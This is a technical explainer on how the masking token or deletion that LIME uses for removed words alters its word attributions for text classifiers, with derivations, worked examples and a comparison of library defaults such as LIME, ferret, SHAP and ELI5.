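# How the masking token changes LIME's explanations of text

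## How does LIME decide which words to blame?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains the predictions of a machine-learning classifier one at a time. When the input is a text, the explanation is a list of words, each with an attribution, which is a number for that word's effect on the classifier's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, name LIME and SHAP, a related method based on game theory, as the two most widely adopted methods for explaining a model after training.

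LIME scores words by removing some at random from the text, a few thousand times over, and recording how the classifier's output changes. The gap left by each removed word can simply be closed, but it is often filled with a masking token, a fixed string or vocabulary entry used for every removed word. Changing how the gaps are handled can change which words rank highest.

The words LIME weights most heavily matter because people act on them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one post gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and nobody could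 have detected this from its accuracy alone.

### The classifier, its score and its tokens

A text classifier takes a string and returns a number for each class. Here *f* denotes the number for the class being explained, such as "positive" for a film review. Usually *f* is a probability between 0 and 1. Some software instead uses the logit, the raw value that the model computes before converting it to a probability. Interpreto, a library with its own version of LIME, does so by default. LIME needs only this number from the classifier, not its architecture or parameters, which is why the name includes "model-agnostic".

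A neural classifier's tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary and may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) accordingly defines a document as an ordered sequence of tokens. LIME splits the text separately. By default, according to the LIME package's documentation, it splits at anything other than letters, digits and underscores, so "don't" becomes "don" and "t". One LIME word may therefore be three tokens to the classifier. LIME also edits the string before the classifier's tokenizer runs, so the tokenizer processes whatever replaces a removed word like any other text.

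### One review, step by step

LIME represents a review as a row of ones, one for each distinct word, so "Slow start but the acting is superb throughout" becomes a row of eight ones. An altered copy of the review, called a perturbed sample, gets a row of the same length with a 0 for each word that was removed. By default, a word has one place in the row however often it occurs, so if a review uses "good" ten times, LIME removes either all ten or none. Users can change this setting to give each occurrence its own place.

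*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the LIME package chooses which words to remove, based on its code as of October 2020. If the text has *d* distinct words, LIME first draws a number *s* between 1 and *d*, each equally likely. It then picks *s* words, with every set of that size equally likely, and removes them. By default, LIME draws 5,000 samples this way. Our eight-word review has only 255 possible perturbed versions, so LIME scores many of them repeatedly. A review with 35 distinct words has more than 34 billion, so 5,000 samples cover only a tiny fraction of them. This is one reason two runs of LIME on the same text can give somewhat different attributions.

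The classifier now scores each sample. The table shows the original and three samples. The scores are made up, and the weights come from the formula below the table.

| Words still present | 0/1 vector | Words removed | Weight | Score *f* (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| all but "slow" | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| slow, the, acting, is | 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
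| the, superb | 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The weight makes samples count for less the further they are from the original. LIME measures the distance by the angle between a sample's row and the row of all ones, and Mardaoui and Garreau point out that this distance depends only on how many words are missing:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

π does not depend on which words are missing or what has replaced them. The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls. Its default is 0.25 (entered as 25 in the package, where distances are multiplied by 100). Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it, and the choice can affect the explanation. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

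LIME then fits the surrogate model, a linear formula that tries to predict the classifier's score from the zeros and ones alone. Each word *j* gets a coefficient β_j, and there is one constant β₀. For sample *i*, the formula adds β₀ to the coefficients of the words still present. LIME picks the coefficients that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

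Here *f_i* is the classifier's score on sample *i*, *z_ij* is 1 if word *j* is present in that sample and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the sample's weight. The first term is the weighted squared error of the formula's predictions, and the second penalizes large coefficients, which makes this ridge regression. LIME fits the formula with scikit-learn's *Ridge* and leaves λ at its default of 1. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen words, the penalty is tiny compared with the error term, and Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis.

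The 2016 paper defined the objective more generally, as a measure of misfit plus a measure of complexity, and allowed any simple model as the surrogate. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues chose a linear model with at most *K* words. They used a different regression, the lasso, to pick the words and then fitted the coefficients by least squares. The current code keeps the two stages, but by default it ranks the words with a ridge fit on all of them, keeps the top ten, and fits again on those. If the user asks for six words or fewer, it instead adds words one at a time, choosing the word that most improves the fit at each step. In a long review, a word that narrowly misses selection therefore gets no attribution.

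Finally, LIME ranks the words by the absolute size of their coefficients, so a word that pushes strongly against the class can rank above one that pushes weakly for it. The top-k words are the first *k* in this order. A reader can treat a coefficient as an approximate change in probability. In an example from LIME's repository, a random forest gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the result in the repository is close to that.

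### What the classifier mostly scores

LIME's sampling changes a text heavily, removing about half of its distinct words on average. Since every value of *s* from 1 to *d* is equally likely, the average sample is missing (*d* + 1)/2 words, and any given word remains with probability (*d* − 1)/(2*d*). For the eight-word review, that means 4.5 words removed on average and a 44% chance that a given word remains. For a review with 35 distinct words, the chance is 49%. One in eight samples of the short review has no words left at all. Interpreto's default perturbation probability of 0.5 changes the text by a similar amount.

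LIME's weights reduce the influence of samples that are missing many words, but only partly. The empty sample has a weight of 0.0003, while a sample missing half its words still has a weight of 0.5. For the short review, the weighted average share of missing words is about a third, and samples missing at least half their words hold 28% of the total weight. As texts get longer, the weighted average settles near 30%. The coefficients therefore depend considerably on how the classifier scores fragments that nobody would write.

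Leave-one-out is an alternative to LIME that alters the text much less. It scores a word by the change in the model's output when that word alone is removed, and it needs just one altered text per word. Some of LIME's samples also lack exactly one word, but for a 35-word review these make up only about one sample in 35.

LIME's heavy deletion has a purpose, as a small model from Mardaoui and Garreau's paper shows. The model returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains all three words, removing any one of them leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives each an attribution of zero, even though they are the only words that affect the output. LIME also removes words in combination, so it gives all three clearly positive coefficients, with the largest for "food", and leaves the other words near zero. Mardaoui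 and Garreau derived this result mathematically, and 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review agreed with it.

That proof covers models that use only which words are present, and the same authors obtained a similarly reassuring result for linear models on word frequencies. Both kinds of model treat a review as a list of words, so removing half the words leaves a shorter list. (In a frequency model, removing words also gives the remaining ones larger values, because the frequencies are usually rescaled.) For a neural classifier trained on whole sentences, however, "slow the acting is" may be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those it was trained on, and its scores on such inputs may be erratic. Lopardo and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of methods that explain by sampling.

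Erratic scores would make the explanation less faithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, as distinct from how convincing it looks to people. Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local faithfulness, meaning that the surrogate should match the classifier near the text being explained but may be wrong elsewhere. They proposed estimating this from the perturbed samples, and the package reports R², the share of the variation in the scores that the linear formula reproduces. A high R² is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only that the formula fits the scores on the samples LIME generated. If those scores are strange in a regular way, a linear formula can still fit them very well.

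### The missing step

Attribution methods generally compare the real input with a baseline, or reference input, in which features are treated as absent. SHAP, for example, divides the difference between the model's actual prediction and its prediction at the baseline among the features, so changing the baseline changes the amount to divide. In LIME, the nearest equivalent is the row of all zeros, for which the surrogate predicts just the constant β₀.

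The surrogate can use a row of zeros and ones, but the classifier needs a string, so each row must be converted back into text before it can be scored. Ribeiro and colleagues say little about this conversion beyond that LIME "recovers" each sample in its original form and then obtains the score. They specify that a 0 in an image means a patch turned grey, but for text they refer only to the presence or absence of a word, which does not determine what string the classifier receives when a word is absent.

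Suppose the row has a single 0, at "superb". The classifier could receive "Slow start but the acting is throughout", or the same sentence with UNKWORDZ or another adjective in place of "superb". The row and its weight π are the same in each case. Only the score *f* can differ, and the regression will attribute any difference to the absence of "superb".

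## What does LIME put in place of a removed word?

By default, the LIME package puts nothing in place of a removed word and joins the remaining text. If the user changes one setting, it inserts the string UNKWORDZ. Other libraries run LIME with different defaults, and one uses a mask token from the classifier's vocabulary.

### Deletion or UNKWORDZ

Two arguments of LIME's text explainer, `bow` (short for "bag of words") and `mask_string`, control the replacement. According to the LIME documentation, when `bow` is True, the default, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. When `bow` is False, LIME treats each occurrence as a separate word and replaces it with `mask_string`, which is UNKWORDZ unless the user supplies something else.

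With `bow=True`, LIME represents the sentence "The plot is good and the cast is good" as a row of seven zeros and ones, because the two occurrences of "is" share one place, as do those of "good". ("The" and "the" count as different words, since LIME does not ignore capitals.) Removing "good" leaves "The plot is and the cast is". With `bow=False`, the row has nine places, and removing only the last word gives "The plot is good and the cast is UNKWORDZ".

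The LIME code stores the spaces and punctuation between words as separate pieces and never removes them. Deleting a word therefore leaves two spaces in a row, and any comma that followed the word stays. The extra space makes no difference to BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt into a text classifier, because BERT's tokenizer ignores repeated spaces. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes spaces, so the extra space becomes an extra token.

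The `bow` setting controls both how LIME groups repeated words and what it puts in their place. The documentation says to set it to False only if the classifier uses word order. Nearly every neural text classifier does, so users who follow this advice also switch from deleting words to replacing them with UNKWORDZ. They can get deletion back by passing an empty `mask_string`. No setting replaces every occurrence of a word with a masking token at once, because the code ignores `mask_string` when `bow` is True. A user who passes "[MASK]" but forgets to change `bow` gets deletion without a warning.

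Mardaoui and Garreau analysed the default, so their mathematical results describe LIME with deletion.

The settings also determine what remains when LIME removes every word. Deletion leaves only spaces and punctuation, while a masking token leaves a row of identical strings. *Excessive Duplicated Sentences in LIME Text Output*, a GitHub bug report by smbslt3, describes running LIME on the eight-word sentence "The whole new iPhone 15 Pro is awesome" with an underscore as the masking token. smbslt3 found 599 duplicates, and the most frequent sample had no words left. This is normal for such a short text, and the empty samples carry almost no weight in the explanation.

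### What a tokenizer does with UNKWORDZ

The classifier treats UNKWORDZ as an ordinary string of eight letters, even though it looks like the name of an unknown-word token, so its effect depends on the classifier's vocabulary.

For some classifiers, UNKWORDZ has the same effect as deletion. The newsgroup classifier in the LIME repository counts words from a fixed vocabulary and ignores all others, so "is UNKWORDZ throughout" and "is throughout" produce the same counts. The counts would differ only if the classifier also counted pairs of neighbouring words, because deletion creates the new pair "is throughout" and UNKWORDZ does not.

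BERT's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into pieces, first taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what comes next, and so on. It outputs [UNK], its token for unknown words, only if this fails. In an example that Lightrun reproduces from a bug report, the tokenizer split "RINDIRIZZA" into six pieces ("RI", "ND", "IR", "I", "Z" and "ZA"), but turned "Ġwann", which starts with a dotted G, into [UNK].

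The standard lower-case version of BERT has every English letter in its vocabulary, so it always splits UNKWORDZ into pieces instead of turning it into [UNK]. The exact pieces vary between tokenizers. Each piece has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, which was learned from real words. If the first piece is "un", its embedding partly reflects words such as "unfunny".

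Users can avoid this by choosing a string that the tokenizer recognises as a special token, but this is easy to get wrong. According to a comment in smbslt3's code, the underscore was chosen in order to use "a special token present in the model". But the model was ELECTRA, a relative of BERT. Its mask token is [MASK], and its tokenizer treats an underscore as ordinary punctuation.

A tokenizer can fail to recognise the mask token even when the string is written correctly. Lightrun's *`bert-base-uncased` tokenizer broke around special tokens in v2.2.1* reproduces a bug report about a 2019 version of Hugging Face's transformers library, which many researchers use to run these models. That version split a typed "[MASK]" into an opening bracket, the word "mask" and a closing bracket. Current versions normally recognise the string for BERT, but other models write their mask tokens differently.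 Users can register extra special tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documentation. A newly registered token starts with an embedding that the model has never trained on.

### Other libraries, other defaults

The table compares the default settings of several libraries, including SHAP's, which faces the same choice whenever it hides part of a text.

| Software | Default replacement | How it handles repeated words |
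|---|---|---|
| LIME | deletion | removes all occurrences together |
| LIME with `bow=False` | UNKWORDZ | treats each occurrence separately |
| ferret | the tokenizer's mask token | treats each token separately |
| DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* | UNKWORDZ | treats each occurrence separately |
| SHAP | the tokenizer's mask token, or "..." if it has none | treats each token separately |
| ELI5 | deletion | separately in about 70% of samples, together in the rest |
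| R version of LIME | deletion | keeps one copy of each distinct word |

ferret, a Python library for explaining BERT-like models, runs the original LIME package on token numbers instead of words. It first converts the text into a string of numbers, one for each token. LIME then replaces some of the numbers with UNKWORDZ, and ferret swaps each UNKWORDZ for the number of the mask token before it converts the string back and scores it. The classifier therefore never receives UNKWORDZ. The numbers appear to include the markers that BERT's tokenizer adds at the start and end of a text, so LIME can mask those too, although ferret sets their attributions to zero afterwards. This matters because BERT classifiers usually base their prediction on the start marker.

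ferret's developers note in a code comment that results differ depending on whether tokens are "masked or removed before inference". They planned to let users choose, but the "remove" option only raises an error, because they had not decided how to handle samples with no tokens left. ferret also draws fewer samples. It uses the square of the number of tokens, up to 5,000, so a review with ten tokens gets 100 samples where the LIME package would draw 5,000.

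DIANNA, another Python library that wraps the LIME package, leaves `mask_string` empty, so LIME replaces removed words with its default, UNKWORDZ. A user could expect the tokenizer's mask token instead, because DIANNA's *lime_text* page lists a tokenizer with a mask token among the requirements, but the code uses the tokenizer only to split the text. BERT's own tokenizer can also cause an error, because it marks the later pieces of a split word with "##" and LIME stops when it cannot find those characters in the original text.

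SHAP can also replace several hidden tokens in a row with a single mask token. The classifier's input then does not show how many words are missing. The fallback "..." mostly applies to generative models such as GPT-2, whose tokenizers have no mask token. Unlike UNKWORDZ, an ellipsis is common in real writing, where it can suggest hesitation or sarcasm.

ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, lets users set the replacement and the handling of repeated words independently, while the LIME package combines the two choices. The ELI5 documentation suggests using a string such as "UNKN" as the replacement to keep the number of tokens constant. By default, ELI5 mixes samples that remove single occurrences of a word (weight 0.7) with samples that remove all occurrences together (weight 0.3). It also fits a different surrogate, a logistic regression on single words and pairs of words.

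The R version of LIME changes the text more than the others do. Its default tokenizer, in *R/character.R*, discards punctuation, and the package then builds samples from one copy of each distinct word. A sample can therefore lack commas and repeated words that the sampling step did not remove. Users can keep each occurrence separate with the `keep_word_position` setting. The R package also avoids empty samples. A test in the copy hosted by win-builder (2025), a service that checks R packages, generates 5,000 samples of "this is a test" and confirms that each contains some text.

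Two papers can therefore both report "LIME with default settings" but use different settings. A script on GitHub for explaining the sentiment of tweets calls the LIME package without setting `bow` or `mask_string`, so it deletes words. With ferret's defaults, it would have masked tokens instead. The unit of removal and the number of samples would also have changed, so the replacement would be only one possible reason for any difference in the explanations. To make an explanation reproducible, a paper needs to name the library and its version, the values of `bow` and `mask_string` where they apply, and the tokenizer.

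### One sentence, four replacements

The table shows what a BERT classifier receives when LIME removes "Slow" and "superb" from the review in the first section. It treats each English word as one token and omits the start and end markers. Here *k* is the number of pieces in UNKWORDZ, and the sampled words are invented.

| Replacement | Text | Tokens | Position of "throughout" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original) | Slow start but the acting is superb throughout | 8 | 8 |
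| deletion | start but the acting is throughout | 6 | 6 |
| UNKWORDZ | UNKWORDZ start but the acting is UNKWORDZ throughout | 6 + 2*k* | 6 + 2*k* |
| [MASK] | [MASK] start but the acting is [MASK] throughout | 8 | 8 |
| sampled words | Strong start but the acting is wooden throughout | 8 | 8 |

LIME gives all four altered texts the same row and weight, but they are four different inputs to the classifier. Positions matter because BERT adds a second list of numbers to each token's embedding to encode its place in the text. If "throughout" moves from eighth place to sixth, its representation changes.

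### What each replacement changes

The next table lists these replacements and several others, again for a BERT-type classifier. LIME normally only needs to send the classifier a text and read the score, but some of these replacements require more than that.

| Replacement | Did training include it? | Length and positions | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| deletion | words yes, many of the fragments no | text shrinks, later words move forward | text only |
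| arbitrary string | its pieces yes, the string usually no | text often grows, later words move back | text only |
| [UNK] | rarely | one token per removed word | text, if the tokenizer recognises it |
| [PAD] | only as hidden filler | one token per removed word | text, if the tokenizer recognises it |
| [MASK] | yes in pre-training, usually not afterwards | one token per removed word | text, if the tokenizer recognises it |
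| zero vector | no | unchanged | the model's embeddings |
| blocked attention | only for filler | unchanged | the model's attention mask |
| neutral word | yes | unchanged if token counts match | text only |
| sampled word | word yes, combination perhaps not | unchanged if token counts match | text, plus a source of words |

Replacing a removed word with one token keeps the text's length constant only if the word was a single token. When LIME replaces a three-token word with one [MASK], the text becomes two tokens shorter. ferret avoids this by masking each token separately.

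An advantage of **deletion** is that it leaves only real words in the text. The sample may even be a normal sentence, as when "The film is not good" becomes "The film is good". But deletion also puts words next to each other that were not adjacent in the original text.

**An arbitrary string** holds the removed word's place but adds new text to the sample. UNKWORDZ adds several unfamiliar pieces for each removed word, so a sample with many removals can be longer than the original and consist mostly of these pieces.

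**[UNK]** is more common in some classifiers' training data than in others'. Older classifiers that worked with whole words used it for every word outside their vocabulary. BERT can split almost any English word into known pieces, so [UNK] seldom appears in its training data.

Software often processes several texts at once, using **[PAD]** to fill up the shorter ones until all have the same length. It tells the model to ignore this filler. If LIME puts [PAD] in the middle of a sentence, however, the tokenizer normally marks it as part of the text, so the classifier has to process a token that it could always ignore in training. Other attribution methods also use [PAD], and a later section compares it with [MASK] in those methods.

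**[MASK]** is the best candidate to represent a missing word in BERT, because BERT learned to fill it in. According to Methods Bites, a blog on social-science methods, this task is part of pre-training, the first phase of training on large amounts of text. It hides 15% of the tokens, most of them behind [MASK], and the model predicts the originals. LIME usually hides a much larger share. Fine-tuning then turns the model into a classifier by training it on labelled texts, which usually contain no [MASK]. The model has therefore learned how to treat [MASK] when predicting words but not when predicting sentiment.

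**A zero vector** replaces the removed word's embedding. BERT then adds a position embedding and rescales the result, so the input to its first layer is not zero and corresponds to no token in the vocabulary. LIME also cannot make this change by editing the text.

**Blocked attention** leaves the word where it is but stops the other tokens from using it. Attention lets each token's representation take in information from the rest of the text, and an attention mask lists the tokens to ignore. In *SHAP Value [MASK] vs attention mask*, a Hugging Face forum user suggested that this would be cleaner than inserting [MASK]. It removes the word's content without adding a new token or moving the others. During BERT's training, however, the attention mask hid only the filler after the end of a text, so the model wasn't trained on gaps in the middle of a sentence.

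**A neutral word** such as "thing" is familiar to the classifier, but whether it is neutral depends on the task. "Film" may reveal little about the sentiment of a film review, but it would be strong evidence for a classifier that sorts articles by topic. The word may also not fit the grammar of the sentence. "The acting is thing throughout" is hardly more natural than the version with [MASK].

**Sampled words** can come from a list, for example in proportion to how often each word occurs in the training data, or from a language model that predicts what fits the gap. The sampled words themselves affect the classifier's score, as "wooden" does in the example above. Because the draw is random, the same row of zeros and ones can also produce different texts and scores, so a stable explanation may need more samples.

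## How can the replacement change the ranking of words?

The replacement affects only the classifier's scores, but this can change a coefficient's size, sign and rank. The effect depends on how the classifier combines words. The derivation below starts with a classifier that adds up a score for each word, then lets text length affect the total, and then lets words change each other's meaning. All scores in the examples are invented.

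### If every word adds a fixed amount

Suppose that each word *w* adds a fixed amount *e(w)* to the score, whatever the other words are. The replacement *r* stands in the text like any other word, so it adds a fixed amount *e(r)*. With a constant *c* and *d* words, a sample's score is

$$f = c + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \big[ z_j\, e(w_j) + (1-z_j)\, e(r) \big] = c + d\,e(r) + \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j \big[ e(w_j) - e(r) \big]$$

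The right-hand side has the same form as LIME's surrogate model, a constant plus one coefficient for each word still present. The surrogate can therefore match the scores exactly. Apart from the effect of the tiny ridge penalty, LIME's coefficient for each word is *e(w)* − *e(r)*, regardless of how LIME samples or weights the texts. This is how much more the word adds to the score than its replacement does, so it equals the word's own contribution only if the replacement adds nothing.

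The table shows a text of three words with three possible replacements.

| Word | *e(w)* | Coefficient if *e(r)* = 0 | if *e(r)* = +0.6 | if *e(r)* = +1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | +2.0 | +2.0 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| dull | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −2.7 |
| film | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

All three columns use the same classifier. With a neutral replacement, "great" ranks first. With a replacement worth +0.6, "dull" ranks first and "film" changes from slightly positive to clearly negative. With a replacement worth +1.2, "great" ranks last.

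LIME ranks words by the absolute size of their coefficients, which here is the distance between *e(w)* and *e(r)*. "Great" and "dull" swap ranks when *e(r)* passes +0.25, the midpoint between their values, and "great" and "film" swap at +1.05. The signed order, from most positive to most negative, stays the same because the replacement shifts every coefficient by the same amount.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved the corresponding result for images, where LIME removes patches of pixels instead of words. For a linear model, a patch's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel's value and the replacement's value. They checked this on a handwritten digit with black as the replacement. The model had large weights in the lower right corner, but the patch there was already black, so LIME gave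 it a coefficient of zero.

By default, the image version of LIME replaces a patch with its average colour. If the patch is a uniform colour, the replacement is identical, so the patch cannot get any weight, however much the model relies on it. Garreau and Mardaoui point out this danger for models in general. The equivalent in text is a word that adds the same amount to the model's output as the masking token does.

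A masking token's name does not show whether it is neutral. The classifier computes *e(r)* for the token, and for a string such as UNKWORDZ, *e(r)* is the total for all its pieces. One of the classifiers in *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) averages the vectors of all tokens before making a decision. When every token was masked, this classifier did not give all classes the same score, although the input contained no information about any of them.

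The additive score in the example is unbounded, like a logit, while LIME usually explains a probability. If the standard logistic curve converts the score into a probability, and all eight versions of the three-word text count equally, the coefficients for "great", "dull" and "film" are 0.41, −0.29 and 0.02 with the neutral replacement, and 0.23, −0.35 and −0.08 with the replacement worth +0.6. The top word still changes from "great" to "dull", but the gap between these two words, which was 3.5 in every column of the table, shrinks from 0.70 to 0.58. This is because the positive replacement pushes many samples towards 1, where the logistic curve is flatter and replacing a word changes the probability less.

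### If the length of the text matters

Deletion is neutral in the additive classifier because a missing word adds nothing, but it is not neutral if the classifier averages the words' values instead of summing them. The average for "great", "dull" and "film" is 0.2. Deleting "film" raises it to (2.0 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25, so "film" appears to count against the class. Replacing "film" with a token worth zero lowers the average to (2.0 − 1.5 + 0)/3 = 0.167, so "film" appears to count in favour.

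Deletion effectively compares each word with the rest of the text. "Film" has a value of +0.1, which is above zero but below the average of the other two words, so deleting it raises the average.

The same happens when LIME deletes many words at once. Let *M* be the average value of all the words in the original text. A sample in which *k* words remain has the score

$$f = M + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j \big[ e(w_j) - M \big]$$

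Samples with *k* words left have an average score of *M* for every *k*, so the number of remaining words does not by itself explain any of the variation, and only each word's difference from *M* does. LIME's coefficient for a word is therefore *e(w)* − *M* times a positive constant shared by all words, if we ignore the samples with no words left, which have almost no weight. With a masking token, the text keeps its length and the coefficient is (*e(w)* − *e(r)*)/*d*.

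A review that consists almost entirely of praise shows how much this can matter. The average value of the four words below is 1.225.

| Word | Value | Coefficient with a token worth zero | Value minus average (deletion, up to a constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +1.7 | +0.425 | +0.475 |
| gripping | +1.6 | +0.400 | +0.375 |
| moving | +1.5 | +0.375 | +0.275 |
| film | +0.1 | +0.025 | −1.125 |

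"Film" ranks last, with almost no weight, when LIME uses the zero-valued token, but ranks first, as strong evidence against the class, when LIME deletes words instead. From the deletion ranking, a user could conclude that the classifier is biased against "film", when it treats the word as nearly neutral.

Few classifiers average fixed word values in this way, but many contain a similar step. Some average the vectors of all tokens, as in the example from *What You Read is What You Classify*. BERT's attention is a weighted average whose weights add up to one, so when a token disappears, its weight goes to the remaining tokens.

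Classifiers based on word frequencies often rescale their input too. Mardaoui and Garreau analysed LIME with deletion for linear models that use TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. The software rescales each text's vector of TF-IDF values to length one, so deleting a word increases the values of the remaining words. They found that, for long texts, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value. The factor of 1.36 is the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking.

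This approximation leaves out small terms, each of order 1/*d*, which describe how deleting one word changes the contribution of another. Each word has about *d* such terms, and they can add up if most of the model's coefficients have the same sign. Suppose a text has four words with equal TF-IDF values of 0.5 and model coefficients of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Deleting the word with coefficient 0 raises the other three values to 0.577 and the score from 1.5 to 1.73, so a word that the model gives no weight appears to count against the class. In their experiments, Mardaoui and Garreau drew the model's coefficients at random from a distribution centred on zero, so positive and negative terms would mostly have cancelled. They also note that they could not prove that LIME gives zero weight to words the model does not use, although this can be proved for LIME on tabular data.

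### If words change each other's meaning

So far, the masking token has shifted every coefficient of the unbounded score by the same amount, so the signed order has stayed the same. The token can change that order when a text contains negation, because "good" raises the score in most texts but lowers it after "not".

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "not good" a score of −1. LIME can produce three altered versions, and the table gives their scores with two replacements, A and B.

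| Text | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| not good | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| *r* good | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| not *r* | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| *r r* | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The classifier treats "*r* good" as praise with A and as mild criticism with B. The latter could happen if the token resembled a negation, as UNKWORDZ might when its first piece is "un".

To keep the arithmetic short, let all four versions count equally, which simplifies LIME's sampling and weighting. A word's coefficient is then the average score of the texts that contain it minus the average score of the texts that do not. With A:

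$$\beta_{\text{not}} = \frac{-1.0 - 0.3}{2} - \frac{1.0 + 0.0}{2} = -1.15, \qquad \beta_{\text{good}} = \frac{-1.0 + 1.0}{2} - \frac{-0.3 + 0.0}{2} = +0.15$$

With B:

$$\beta_{\text{not}} = \frac{-1.0 - 0.2}{2} - \frac{-0.6 - 0.4}{2} = -0.10, \qquad \beta_{\text{good}} = \frac{-1.0 - 0.6}{2} - \frac{-0.2 - 0.4}{2} = -0.50$$

With A, LIME attributes the negative score to "not" and gives "good" a small positive weight. With B, it attributes the negative score mainly to "good". This changes both the top word and the signed order, since "good" now has the more negative weight.

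This happens because the effect of "not" depends on whether "good" is present. With A, adding "not" changes the score by −2.0 when "good" is present and by −0.3 when the replacement stands in its place, so the coefficient is the average, −1.15. With B, the two effects are −0.4 and +0.2. When words interact, each coefficient is an average over contexts that depend partly on the replacement.

The surrogate's fit to the scores does not reveal the problem. R² is higher with B (0.74) than with A (0.65), although B produces the explanation that most readers would find odd.

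Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, list averaging over all the versions with equal weight as the Banzhaf value, one of several ways to turn the scores of altered inputs into attributions. The image version of LIME comes close to this because it draws every combination of patches with equal probability. If the bandwidth is large enough that all samples have nearly the same weight, its coefficients are these differences between averages.

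### A formula for LIME's coefficients

For text, LIME draws the number of removed words first, so not every combination is equally likely. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the coefficients that LIME approaches under this scheme as the number of samples grows. If the bandwidth and the number of distinct words are both large, their formula becomes

$$\beta_j \approx 3\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid w_j \text{ kept}\big] - \frac{3}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid w_k \text{ kept}\big]$$

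Here *X* is a random sample, and E[*f(X)* | *w_j* kept] is the classifier's average score on the samples that still contain word *j*. The second term is the same for every word, so LIME's signed order is the order of these average scores. On average, about a third of the other words are missing from the samples that contain a given word. The replacement fills these gaps, so the average scores depend on how the classifier handles it.

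We can apply the formula to "not good" by supposing that the phrase is part of a long text whose other words have no effect. The coefficients for "not" and "good" are then the same as those calculated above, −1.15 and +0.15 with A, and −0.10 and −0.50 with B. LIME's default bandwidth gives more weight to lightly altered samples, and the coefficients become about −1.4 and −0.1 with A, and −0.2 and −0.6 with B. "Good" loses its positive sign with A, but the top word still changes from "not" to "good" when B replaces A.

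Mardaoui and Garreau's exact formula, which holds for any bandwidth, also shows which samples decide the order of two words. Subtracting one word's coefficient from the other's gives a positive constant times

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi\, z_j f(X)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\pi\, z_k f(X)\big]$$

where π is the sample's weight. Samples that contain both words appear in both terms and cancel out, and samples that contain neither word appear in neither. The signed order of two words therefore depends only on samples that contain one of them without the other. Every such sample has at least one gap in it. The original text contains both words, so the classifier's score on it has no influence on which of them LIME places higher.

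For "not good", the ranking depends on the scores of "not *r*" and "*r* good". With A, "not *r*" scores −0.3 and "*r* good" scores +1.0, so "not" ranks below "good". With B, the scores are −0.2 and −0.6, so "good" ranks below "not".

Another result in the same paper makes it possible to describe the effect of any change of replacement. LIME's coefficients are linear in the model, which means that the explanation for the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau confirmed this with two random forests, apart from noise caused by the sampling. Now let *f_A* and *f_B* be the scores that the same classifier gives to the same samples with replacements A and B. Linearity implies that

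$$\beta^{A} - \beta^{B} = \beta^{\,f_A - f_B}$$

The change in the explanation equals the explanation LIME would return for the difference between the two sets of scores. If that difference is the same for every sample, only the constant β₀ changes. If it grows in proportion to the number of removed words, as in the additive example, all the word coefficients shift equally. If it depends on which words are missing, the coefficients shift by different amounts, which can change the order of the words when they are ranked by signed coefficient.

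The formula assumes that the classifier's scores are bounded, as probabilities are. It also ignores the ridge penalty and the step in which LIME keeps only the top words. Because of that step, a small change in a coefficient can change the explanation a lot if it pushes a word out of the top ten.

The theorem is a weak guarantee for real runs of LIME. The number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with a factor of exp(10/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, this factor alone is more than 10⁶⁹. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect the true requirement is far smaller, and in their experiments 5,000 samples were enough for LIME's coefficients to agree well with the theory.

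### The [UNK] token in an attention classifier

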